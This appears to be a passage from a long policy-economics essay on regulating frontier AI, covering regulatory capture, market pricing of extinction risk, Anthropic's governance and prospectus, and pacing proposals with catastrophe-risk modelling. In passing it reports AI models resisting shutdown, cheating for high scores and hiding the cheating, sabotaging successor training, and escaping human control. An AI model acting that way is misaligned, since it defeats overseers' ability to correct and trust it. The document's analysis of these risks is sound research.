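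David Sacks made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he accused the company of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53, California's disclosure law.

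Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing". He said the company would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed the state law only because Congress had not acted. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

SB 53 has such a threshold, at $500 million of yearly revenue, so its main duties don't reach most start-ups. The exemption is a good answer to Sacks here, especially because compliance costs so little. It would be a weaker answer if the law set up an expensive approval system. A developer that had just crossed the threshold would lose a tenth of its revenue to a $50 million cost, at about the time it might start to threaten the leaders. A revenue-based exemption can also leave a safety gap, because a well-funded lab could train a dangerous model before it sold anything.

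Anthropic's support for regulation doesn't settle the argument, because a company caught in a race would also want common rules. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies' calls for regulation need not come only from public-minded restraint, since common rules ease the pressure to sacrifice safety. Whether other companies want the rule is a better test. If SB 53 protected large developers from start-ups, other large developers should have wanted it too, but Anthropic was the only major one to support it publicly. OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Anthropic could still have hoped that the law would cost its large rivals more than itself.

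Companies can also capture regulators to get weaker rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how companies that move to lightly regulated countries share some of the gains with them, which gives those countries a reason to keep their rules light. Ireland attracted technology companies this way, and the jobs and exports they brought encouraged it to lower taxes and requirements further. A company's opposition to regulation is therefore no better evidence of good motives than its support.

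Keeping competitors out might even make people safer. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers can improve welfare in some circumstances. So even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, the rules it wanted could still reduce the danger, though customers would face higher prices and less choice.

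### Ozone and nuclear power

Rules that bind all rivals have had very different results in older industries. In the 1980s the American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cheap chemicals that cooled refrigerators and damaged the ozone layer. DuPont had resisted limits on CFCs for years, but in 1986 it supported an international limit. Governments agreed on limits the following year in the Montreal Protocol.

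A common explanation is that DuPont expected to profit. The limits would apply to its competitors too, and people would still need refrigerators, so customers would have to buy substitutes. These would cost more, and a large chemical company was well placed to develop them. But DuPont did not yet have substitutes ready to replace CFCs at scale, so it was taking a risk. Its change of position also suggests only what its managers expected, and doesn't show that the limits made the company more valuable.

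Nuclear power companies fared worse. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, regulators tightened safety rules and companies cancelled several planned reactors. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment because it led to a sudden, unexpected and permanent increase in safety regulation. State and local commissions also became more likely to stop electricity companies from passing their operating costs on to customers.

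Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, found that electricity companies' shares had negative abnormal returns after the accident, especially those of companies with nuclear plants. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* disputes this. It argues that the accident also changed how risky the shares were, and finds no abnormal returns after adjusting for that change. But a rise in risk would itself have made the companies less valuable.

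*A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) found larger losses at companies that depended heavily on nuclear power and were already in trouble with the safety regulator, which suggests that investors were worried about regulation. Companies with reactors near cities also lost more, which suggests that investors were worried about accidents too. Share prices reacted to both worries, so these losses don't show what the rules alone would have cost.

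Once the rules changed, CFC makers could sell their customers a more expensive replacement, while nuclear operators had already built their reactors, could not freely raise prices, and competed with coal plants that the new safety rules did not cover. An AI developer would be more like DuPont if a rule let it charge extra for a safer model and bound every serious rival. It would be more like a nuclear operator if the rule followed an accident, left it paying for data centres it could not fully use, and let customers switch to models outside the rule. Defending SB 53, Clark said that openness now could help AI avoid the restrictive reaction that nuclear power had faced.

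## Whether shareholders and share prices take account of extinction

In the race models, a common safety rule raises company value only if investors count the risk of catastrophe. The same is true of an ordinary valuation. A company's future cash is worth nothing to owners who are dead, or who have lost control of everything they own to an AI system. Investors should therefore mark down each future year's cash for the chance that nobody is left to enjoy it. If catastrophe has the same chance, *h*, of happening each year, the short formula becomes roughly

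*V* = *C* / (*r* + *h* − *g*)

The hazard, *h*, has the same effect as raising the discount rate. Without it, the invented company with $40 billion of cash flow, 7% growth and a 10% required return is worth $1,333 billion. A hazard of 1% a year cuts that to $1,000 billion. Over a decade, that hazard adds up to a probability of almost 10%, slightly less than Evan Hubinger's estimate.

Suppose a rule halves the hazard to 0.5% but also slows the company's growth to 6.5%. The two changes cancel out, so investors who take the hazard into account would pay as much as before.

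| What the rule does | Investors | Value before ($ billion) | Value after ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the hazard, slows growth by half a point | Count the hazard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Halves the hazard, slows growth by half a point | Ignore the hazard | 1,333 | 1,143 | −14% |
| Halves the hazard, growth unchanged | Count the hazard | 1,000 | 1,143 | +14% |
| Halves the hazard, growth unchanged | Ignore the hazard | 1,333 | 1,333 | 0% |

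Fully informed investors could therefore welcome a safety rule, but only if it reduced the yearly hazard by more than it reduced yearly growth. The same condition applies in Fudenberg and Koh's race.

These figures assume the danger never ends. If it lasted only ten years, a 1% hazard would take about 8% off the company's value instead of 25%. A rule that halved the hazard for those ten years but slowed growth by half a percentage point forever would then cost shareholders about a tenth of their money. If the rule's effect on growth ended with the danger, they would break even again.

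### Why prices may leave the hazard out

Many investors may think the hazard is close to zero. The generalist forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 implies a hazard of about 0.005% a year. That would lower the invented company's value by only about $2 billion, too little for anyone to notice the gain if a rule removed the hazard.

If those investors are wrong, their mistake is hard for other traders to correct. Someone who thinks a share is overpriced can normally sell it short, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back later for less. But someone who sells short because she expects extinction can't profit once it happens. She makes money only if other investors come to share her fear, and the price falls, before then.

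Borrowing is a better bet because she wouldn't have to repay the loan after extinction, but the advantage is small. If she borrows for thirty years at 2.75% above inflation and believes there is a 1% chance of extinction each year, she can expect the loan to cost about 1.7% a year above inflation on average. That saving is hardly a reason to stake everything on the loan, and few lenders would lend her a large sum for that long without security.

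A shareholder cannot protect herself from extinction by moving her money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would "perform identically" if AI killed everyone, and the same is true of shares in any other company. Fear of extinction should lower the price of every long-lived asset, while fear of regulation should mainly hurt companies that sell or supply AI.

The market's reaction to Amodei's September essay looks more like the second kind of fear. If his warnings had convinced investors that the hazard was a tenth of a percentage point higher than they had thought, the invented company would have lost 3% of its value, and ordinary companies should have fallen too. But the S&P 500 lost only 0.5% that Monday, and most of its shares rose. The more likely explanation is that few investors changed their minds about extinction, though the prospect of a slowdown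 may instead have reassured them as much as the warnings alarmed them.

### Interest rates as a signal

Prices could still reflect the hazard without anyone betting on it. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them more interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this makes the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, a better signal than share prices. In a standard model,

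real interest rate = *ρ* + *h* + *g* / *σ*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption across the whole economy, and *σ* is how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Growth is in the formula because people who expect to be much richer later also have little reason to save. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use to define the arrival of safe transformative AI, gives a rate of 31%. A hazard of 1% a year adds one percentage point to the rate.

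Both hopes and fears about advanced AI should raise interest rates, but they push share prices in opposite directions. Even good news about AI could lower share prices, because faster growth also raises the rate at which investors discount future profits.

Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the model. They measured real rates from inflation-linked bonds, or by subtracting professional forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. The forecasts covered 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expected ten-year growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

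Nobody has directly tested the link between interest rates and extinction risk, and the best evidence is about individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings suggest that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that investors notice a danger to everyone.

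The American thirty-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In a blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong. By 31 March 2026 the rate had reached 2.75%, its highest in at least twenty years. In a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that this was still within historical norms and that markets were not predicting 30% growth soon.

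The test works better for explosive growth than for extinction. If investors believed in an extinction hazard of 10% a year, real rates would be far above anything in the data. But a 1% hazard, which takes a quarter off the invented company's value, would add only one percentage point to the interest rate. The rate rose by slightly more than that between 2022 and 2026, partly because of other causes such as central banks' fight against inflation and heavy borrowing to build data centres. Interest rates therefore rule out a widespread belief in imminent extinction, but investors could still believe in a hazard big enough to matter to shareholders.

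Economists also disagree about whether AI must raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI keeps inventing goods that people badly want, for example, people may keep saving to buy them, however rich they expect to be. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that short-term rates could reach 10 to 16% with no danger of extinction, because households would compete to build up wealth before AI arrived. In Maresca's later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

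Investment data suggest that companies expect more from AI than low interest rates imply. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) notes that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and could go bankrupt if their profits don't grow to match. This spending is a sign that they expect growth rather than extinction, since a company that expected extinction would have no reason to build data centres.

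### Bond yields around new models

If new AI models made investors expect either rapid growth or extinction, interest rates should rise when a lab releases one. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found the opposite. The paper studied American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Some long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

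To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the real release dates with random ones 5,000 times, keeping the same number in each year. After adjusting for the number of bonds they tested, they found that a result this strong would turn up by chance about 4% of the time using 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time using 30. Dropping any single release, including the one that came days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, made little difference.

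They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 of the 30 releases, and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, which makes it more likely that AI news caused the fall.

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model to infer how releases might have changed investors' expectations. According to the model, the average release lowered the annual consumption growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points, lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of both. An extreme outcome is one that makes money useless, such as extinction or a world where everyone can have whatever they want.

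The falls seem too large to be explained by investors becoming less afraid of extinction as each new model turned out to be harmless. Over 30 releases they would add up to 2.93 points. Investors would therefore have had to put the yearly chance of extinction at 2.93% or more in November 2022, when most of them had never heard of ChatGPT and the thirty-year real rate was below 2%.

Another of their tests suggests that extinction is not the whole explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay out on the same date both become worthless if everyone dies first, so a change in the chance of extinction should not change the ratio of their prices. But the ratio did change around model releases for bonds of about nine years and longer. Investors must therefore also have changed their expectations about a future in which people survive, perhaps about inflation.

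Other economists have proposed explanations in which AI news is good for growth and yields still fall. The gains may go mainly to people who own shares, leaving the workers who hold safe bonds poorer and more eager to save. Rich people who gain from AI may save most of the money and put some of it into bonds. Faster growth may also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, though the price of insurance against a default showed no strong pattern around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

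The study is good evidence that bond investors think AI could affect the whole economy. It provides little evidence about whether they fear extinction, and none that each advance makes them more afraid.

### The AI risks that do appear in prices

Investors seem more ready to price in smaller AI disasters than extinction. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied American companies outside the technology sector when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used ESG scores, which rating firms give for environmental, social and governance practices, to measure how well each company managed social risks. Over about two weeks, the fifth of companies with the worst scores had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the fifth with the best scores gained about 1%.

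The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and scores for privacy and data security mattered most. The price of options that pay out after a very large fall in the share price also rose more for companies with poor scores, but analysts didn't cut their earnings forecasts. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were demanding a higher return for the risk of an AI scandal, such as a data leak or a discrimination lawsuit. They found a similar gap in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman.

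The explanation works only if investors recognised these dangers within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, when many people still thought of it as a toy. On the day of the release, the Federal Reserve's chair also hinted at slower rate rises and the market jumped, which may have affected the two groups of companies differently. Ceccarelli and Wang report that buying the worst-scoring AI-exposed companies and selling the best-scoring ones short would have returned around 55% over 2023 and 2024. That return seems too large to be only a reward for the risk of data leaks.

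The same difficulty affects *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, by Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026). They found that shares which tended to rise with global AI use beat those that didn't by 0.6% a week between January 2024 and April 2026, but they acknowledge that investors may simply have been learning which companies would profit from AI.

Prices would plausibly reflect the risk of a data leak better than the risk of extinction, because after a leak an investor who bought protection is alive to collect on it and the rest of her savings are intact. Yanhui Shen's study of newspaper coverage was similarly limited. It could test whether investors priced misinformation, but not whether they priced failures of AI safety.

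### What directors owe their shareholders

If share prices don't reflect the risk of extinction, a company that slows down for safety will seem to be destroying value. Company law partly determines whether its directors may slow down anyway. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders.

These duties give directors wide discretion, because courts rarely overrule a business decision made in good faith and with enough information. A board could therefore delay a risky model on the grounds that an accident would ruin the company. The delay would be harder to defend if the board admitted that it was making shareholders poorer purely for the benefit of others. In 2010, a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified-ads site Craigslist, whose directors wanted to protect its public-service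 culture rather than its value to shareholders.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic's directors can pursue shareholders' financial interests together with the interests of people affected by the company and its stated mission, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its board would therefore have a stronger legal defence than an ordinary company's board if it gave up profit for safety.

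But the law requires directors to balance these interests, not to put safety first. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce that balance, and at a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's status might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Investors who pay less for that reason think its directors might sacrifice some profit.

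The directors also answer to whoever can replace them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. The founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and together with employees they can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* predicts that the Trust will take charge only after enough founders have left. Fortune (2026) had reported in June, before the prospectus was public, that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. So outside shareholders can't easily force Anthropic's founders to speed up or slow down.

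### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that flaws could pass unnoticed from one generation to the next when AI builds its own successors.

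Risk factors are about harm to the investment, so Anthropic describes even these dangers largely by their effect on its business. If models improve too fast for its safety measures, it expects more accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. It also says an accident at another company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for everyone. That gives shareholders a selfish reason to want rivals regulated, even without considering *h*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

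Anthropic is more guarded about giving up profit. It promises to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but says pacing AI development has to happen across the industry. It also tells investors that it needs AI to take over more of its research and will lose to its rivals if this doesn't happen. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the company was trying to sound normal and was playing down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

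About a month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks without waiting for anyone else. So it will act alone at some cost to itself, but the delay was short, and the prospectus gives investors little reason to expect a long one.

### When shareholders want more than money

In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make as much money as they legally can and let shareholders give to good causes themselves. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in 2017 that this works only if shareholders can undo any harm a company does as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. When they can't, shareholders who care about the harm would rather the company avoided it and earned less. Hart and Zingales concluded that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare rather than maximize market value, and that shareholders should vote on such choices.

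Extinction is an extreme case of their argument, because no dividend could pay to reverse it. Suppose someone owns $10,000 of a developer's shares and a safety measure would cut their price by 5%. She would lose $500, but she and everyone she knows would be less likely to die. Whether the measure is worth $500 to her depends on how much it reduces the danger and what a lower risk of death is worth. Governments estimate the latter with the value of a statistical life. The share price reflects the $500 loss but not the value of the lower risk, so it can't show whether she would be better off overall.

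Hart and Zingales also describe a weakness in their proposal. A buyer who cares only about money can offer shareholders a little more than the current price, and each may sell because her refusal alone wouldn't stop the takeover. At Anthropic the founders' votes prevent such a takeover, but they also mean that outside shareholders couldn't pass anything the founders opposed.

Investors who own shares in many companies may want safety for purely financial reasons. An index fund that holds the whole S&P 500 owns other businesses as well as AI developers, and extinction would wipe out all of them. The index was worth about $69 trillion in early November. If its companies had the same growth and discount rates as the invented company and faced a 1% hazard, halving the hazard would add almost $10 trillion, about six times Anthropic's market value. Such a fund could lose everything it had invested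 in Anthropic and still gain far more than it lost.

The argument fails if the rule also slows the other companies' growth by half a percentage point a year, because that would cancel the gain. It also depends on the fund's managers believing in the hazard. Even if they do, they have little reason to act, because investors judge funds against each other and helping to prevent extinction would protect competitors' portfolios as well as their own.

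### The employees' letter

Employees of AI companies often own shares in them and know more about the danger than most investors. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the think tank IFP, they argue that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that being able to slow it down is a good way to deal with the danger.

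IFP criticises the letter for giving no specific evidence for these claims and for using "pacing" so loosely that it could mean many different policies. IFP finds some support for the first claim and thinks the other two are plausible but hard to test. It also argues that pacing need not hold back the whole industry. Companies could move computing power from the riskiest automated research to serving customers, developing new products or making AI safer. That would give shareholders more cash in the near term but slower growth.

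The letter shows that many insiders wanted the option of slowing down even though using it might make them poorer. But signing required little sacrifice. They asked governments to build the capacity to slow every company, not for their own employers to stop, and a pause that bound every rival would hurt their shares less than a pause by one company. The signers were probably a minority of insiders, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by September. Their request makes most sense if they thought, as in the race models, that no company could slow down for long by itself without falling behind.

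## How strong rules could lower the risk of catastrophe

Slowing AI development down does not make it safer by itself. A model that would be dangerous in 2027 would be just as dangerous in 2028 if nobody had learned anything in between. The case for a strong rule is that it starts a chain of events:

1. The rule makes developers build stronger models more slowly, or makes them move computing power from that work to other uses.
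2. Safety researchers use the extra time or computing power.
3. They find better ways to give models the intended goals, to understand what happens inside them and to test them.
4. Developers apply these methods to later models, which are then less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Any of these steps can fail. A developer might keep building stronger models on computers that the regulator can't see. The freed computing power might all go to customers. Researchers might spend a year on methods that don't work, or that work on today's models but fail on stronger ones. Waiting also carries its own danger, because existing models keep running. In the formula *p* × *f* − *r*, how well the steps work determines *f*, the fraction of the danger that a rule removes.

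### Four ways to slow a developer down

Many people now call for pacing, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what it would mean in practice. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, attempts to be concrete by describing four rules that the US government could impose on American AI developers.

| Rule | Example | What the regulator must observe |
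|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | That no computing power trains or improves a model |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | What each job on the developer's chips is for, and whether the safety research comes out |
| Lag on research models | Only AI that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models are working on AI research |
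| Monthly risk ceiling | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it |

A pause is the easiest of these to enforce, and the AI Futures Project thinks the government could order one with almost no preparation. Developers could still sell access to their existing models. But they could also stockpile training data to use after the pause ended, and their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. The group therefore treats a pause as a stopgap.

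Minimum shares would leave 5% of computing power for making models more capable. They would be hard to enforce because most research mixes safety and capability work, and a regulator knows less about it than the developer does. The AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would then pay the whole cost and give its rivals the benefit. But companies might also keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the findings less useful. The group suggests starting with a safety share of 5% and raising it once the publication rules work.

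The customer share has a loophole too. A friendly outside company could buy access to a developer's model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back to the developer. Developers would have to agree not to buy such data or train on their customers' conversations.

A mandatory delay before new models can be used for AI research matters because AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. If the newest model isn't used for this work, it can't sabotage it or pass its own goals on to the next model. The rule also slows development most when AI is improving itself fast, so people who doubt that AI will do so should expect the rule to slow development only a little.

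The monthly risk ceiling is the only one of the four that limits danger directly. A developer could stay below it by choosing a safer but less efficient design, and could speed up when it had good evidence of safety. Even the proposed 1% is very high by the standards of other industries, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Assessors would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, while companies pressed them for a low figure. A government could also pressure them to punish a company it disliked. The testing nonprofit METR has already published a risk report based on access to several companies, but it gives no numerical estimate.

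### From risk ceilings to limits on research

In August the AI Futures Project considered the risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal rule. By November its blog had published an argument against a similar rule, under which a developer must convince outside auditors that each model is safe. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that auditors would have to rely on contested judgments while under heavy pressure to approve. Dangerous development might then continue with official approval. Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

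The group's newer proposal is to cap the share of computing power that goes into capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each developer to log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Their example company starts with 64% of its computing power in capability research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

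Dean and Larsen (2026) say on the proposal's website that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if developers tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a developer under a 15% cap could secretly use 21%.

Almost any other pacing rule would need the same records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a developer can evade nearly all such rules by doing the forbidden work on chips the auditors don't know about. He also explains that delaying training runs isn't enough, because researchers would go on discovering better algorithms during the delay. A cap on research would slow those discoveries. Without one, researchers could use the new algorithms all at once when training resumed, which might cause a sudden jump in capability, and someone could steal them in the meantime.

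Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, developers would agree not to pass common thresholds until researchers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One threshold might use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki named no initial limit and no date, and the agreement would be among companies. But unlike a rule with a fixed length, this limit would stay in place if the safety research failed.

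### Two kinds of danger and a stock of knowledge

How much a rule would reduce the danger depends on how fast safety research progresses compared with capability research. Gan (2026) models this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model, a companion to the race model described earlier, covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

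In Gan's scenario, a developer moving at full speed devotes 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months, and stronger models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Capability therefore rises slowly for a year and then very fast.

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, which can happen in two ways. An AI system already in use can escape control, and this danger grows the longer developers run systems of a given strength. A newly trained, stronger system can also turn out to be uncontrollable, and this danger depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take. Unless the extra time produces safety knowledge, slowing down therefore increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged.

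Knowledge is what makes a slowdown worthwhile. Gan treats it as a stock that protects every later model and reduces both dangers in the same proportion:

monthly hazard = (danger of running the model + danger of each advance × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. A month of safety research with the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Putting all computing power into safety speeds up learning by a factor of only 2.7, because extra computing power has diminishing returns and half of normal learning doesn't depend on it. For example, developers learn some things by studying the models their customers use.

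The monthly hazards over the 18 months add up to 1.386, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−1.386), or 75%. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. By the end, one more month at the same level would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

### A year of learning, then the same climb

Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both that the combined hazard from three developers never exceeds 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% each, and that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. Twelve months is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if the United States halted.

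Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous to run under that ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes into safety, so they would need at least 17 of the 30 months before the deadline. No rule can therefore keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

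The policy that comes closest to this limit has two phases. In the first, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for a year and makes no stronger models. Its computing power quadruples during that year. In the second, it can repeat the full-speed schedule with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, because an eighth of the larger total equals half of the smaller one. It uses the other 87.5% for more safety research.

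Both promises hold under this strict policy even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Under a cheaper version, which stops for 7.5 months instead of 12 and then gives customers a share of the computing power, they hold only if the research is at least as productive as assumed.

| | Full speed | Strict policy | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
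| Months of safety research before development resumes | 0 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Customers' share of computing power after that | 45% | 0% | 39% |
| Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity | 75% | 2% | 8% |
| Customer services lost over five years | 0% | 13% | 4.1% |
| Customer services lost over two years | 0% | 100% | 52% |

The five-year losses would be very hard on a company, even though they look small. Under the strict policy, customers get nothing for 30 months. Anthropic's reserves might just cover its cloud payments for that long, but it has other bills too. The five-year loss is only 13% because computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the later years count for far more than the early ones. At full speed, the services of the first five years are worth almost 14 times those of the first two.

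The model also assumes that computing power keeps growing whatever the rule. Under the strict policy, a developer with no sales would have to expand its computing power 32-fold before serving any customers. Investors or a government would have to pay for that. If nobody did, the second phase would need a larger share of computing power and leave less for safety. The cheaper policy is more realistic here, since customers are cut off for less than eight months.

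Developers could also move computing power from customers to safety research without changing the development schedule. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Sales would fall now, but the models would improve just as quickly, so shareholders would avoid the slower growth that does most damage to a valuation. The remaining risk would be far higher than after a year of learning.

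### Is time worth more early or late?

The AI Futures Project and Gan disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time late in the process, when moving too fast is most dangerous and AI is smart enough to help with alignment. In its view, one drawback of fixed computing shares is that most of the delay comes early.

In Gan's main scenario, pausing early helps more than pausing late, because what researchers learn at the start protects every later model and waiting is fairly safe while the models are weak. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with the capability researchers' computing power going to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. In the last two months or so, waiting does more harm than good because the model already running is so dangerous.

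A later pause is clearly better than an immediate one only if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of what researchers learned on early models stops working on the final ones. In that case, the best time to start is just after month nine, and the chance of catastrophe is still 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

This comparison may be unfair to late pauses. In the scenario, help from stronger models makes capability research ten times as fast by the end, but Gan allows for at most a threefold gain in safety research here. If AI were as useful for safety work as for capability work, the forecasters' view would look stronger. Nobody knows which assumption is right, and a regulator who waits for a better moment also risks missing it. The AI Futures Project itself warns that officials might not agree that AI has reached the danger point until after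 it has passed that point.

### The number nobody has measured

Every result above depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which no one has measured. Gan acknowledges this and instead works backwards from a judgment. In the AI Futures Project's example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk, and good regulation lowers it to about 40%. Gan treats the regulation as a one-year pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for a year to make that much difference, which comes to 8.3% a month.

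The fall from 75% to 8% depends on the forecasters being right that a year helps a lot, so it is not independent evidence that strong rules work. The AI Futures Project describes itself as highly uncertain and offers the figures only as examples.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI from human feedback, gives reasons to expect less from the research. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a series of lectures, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. When researchers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks no available fix is reliable yet. He still favours slowing down now, partly to build the security and oversight that a sharper slowdown would need later. Amodei is more hopeful. He argued in his September essay that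 safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with those of a few years earlier.

If safety research produced nothing, some of the rules would raise the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario. Minimum shares for customers and safety would raise it by about 5 percentage points, and a long lag on research models by almost 17, because developers would spend more time running dangerous models. A year's pause at the start would still lower it by nearly 5 points, because developers would have more computing power after the pause and would rush through the most dangerous stage. That benefit would disappear if rushing were itself dangerous.

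Gan also compared the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −15 to −71 |
| Pause with freed computing power going to safety | −21 to −68 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | +24 to −74 |
| Lag on research models | +12 to −36 |

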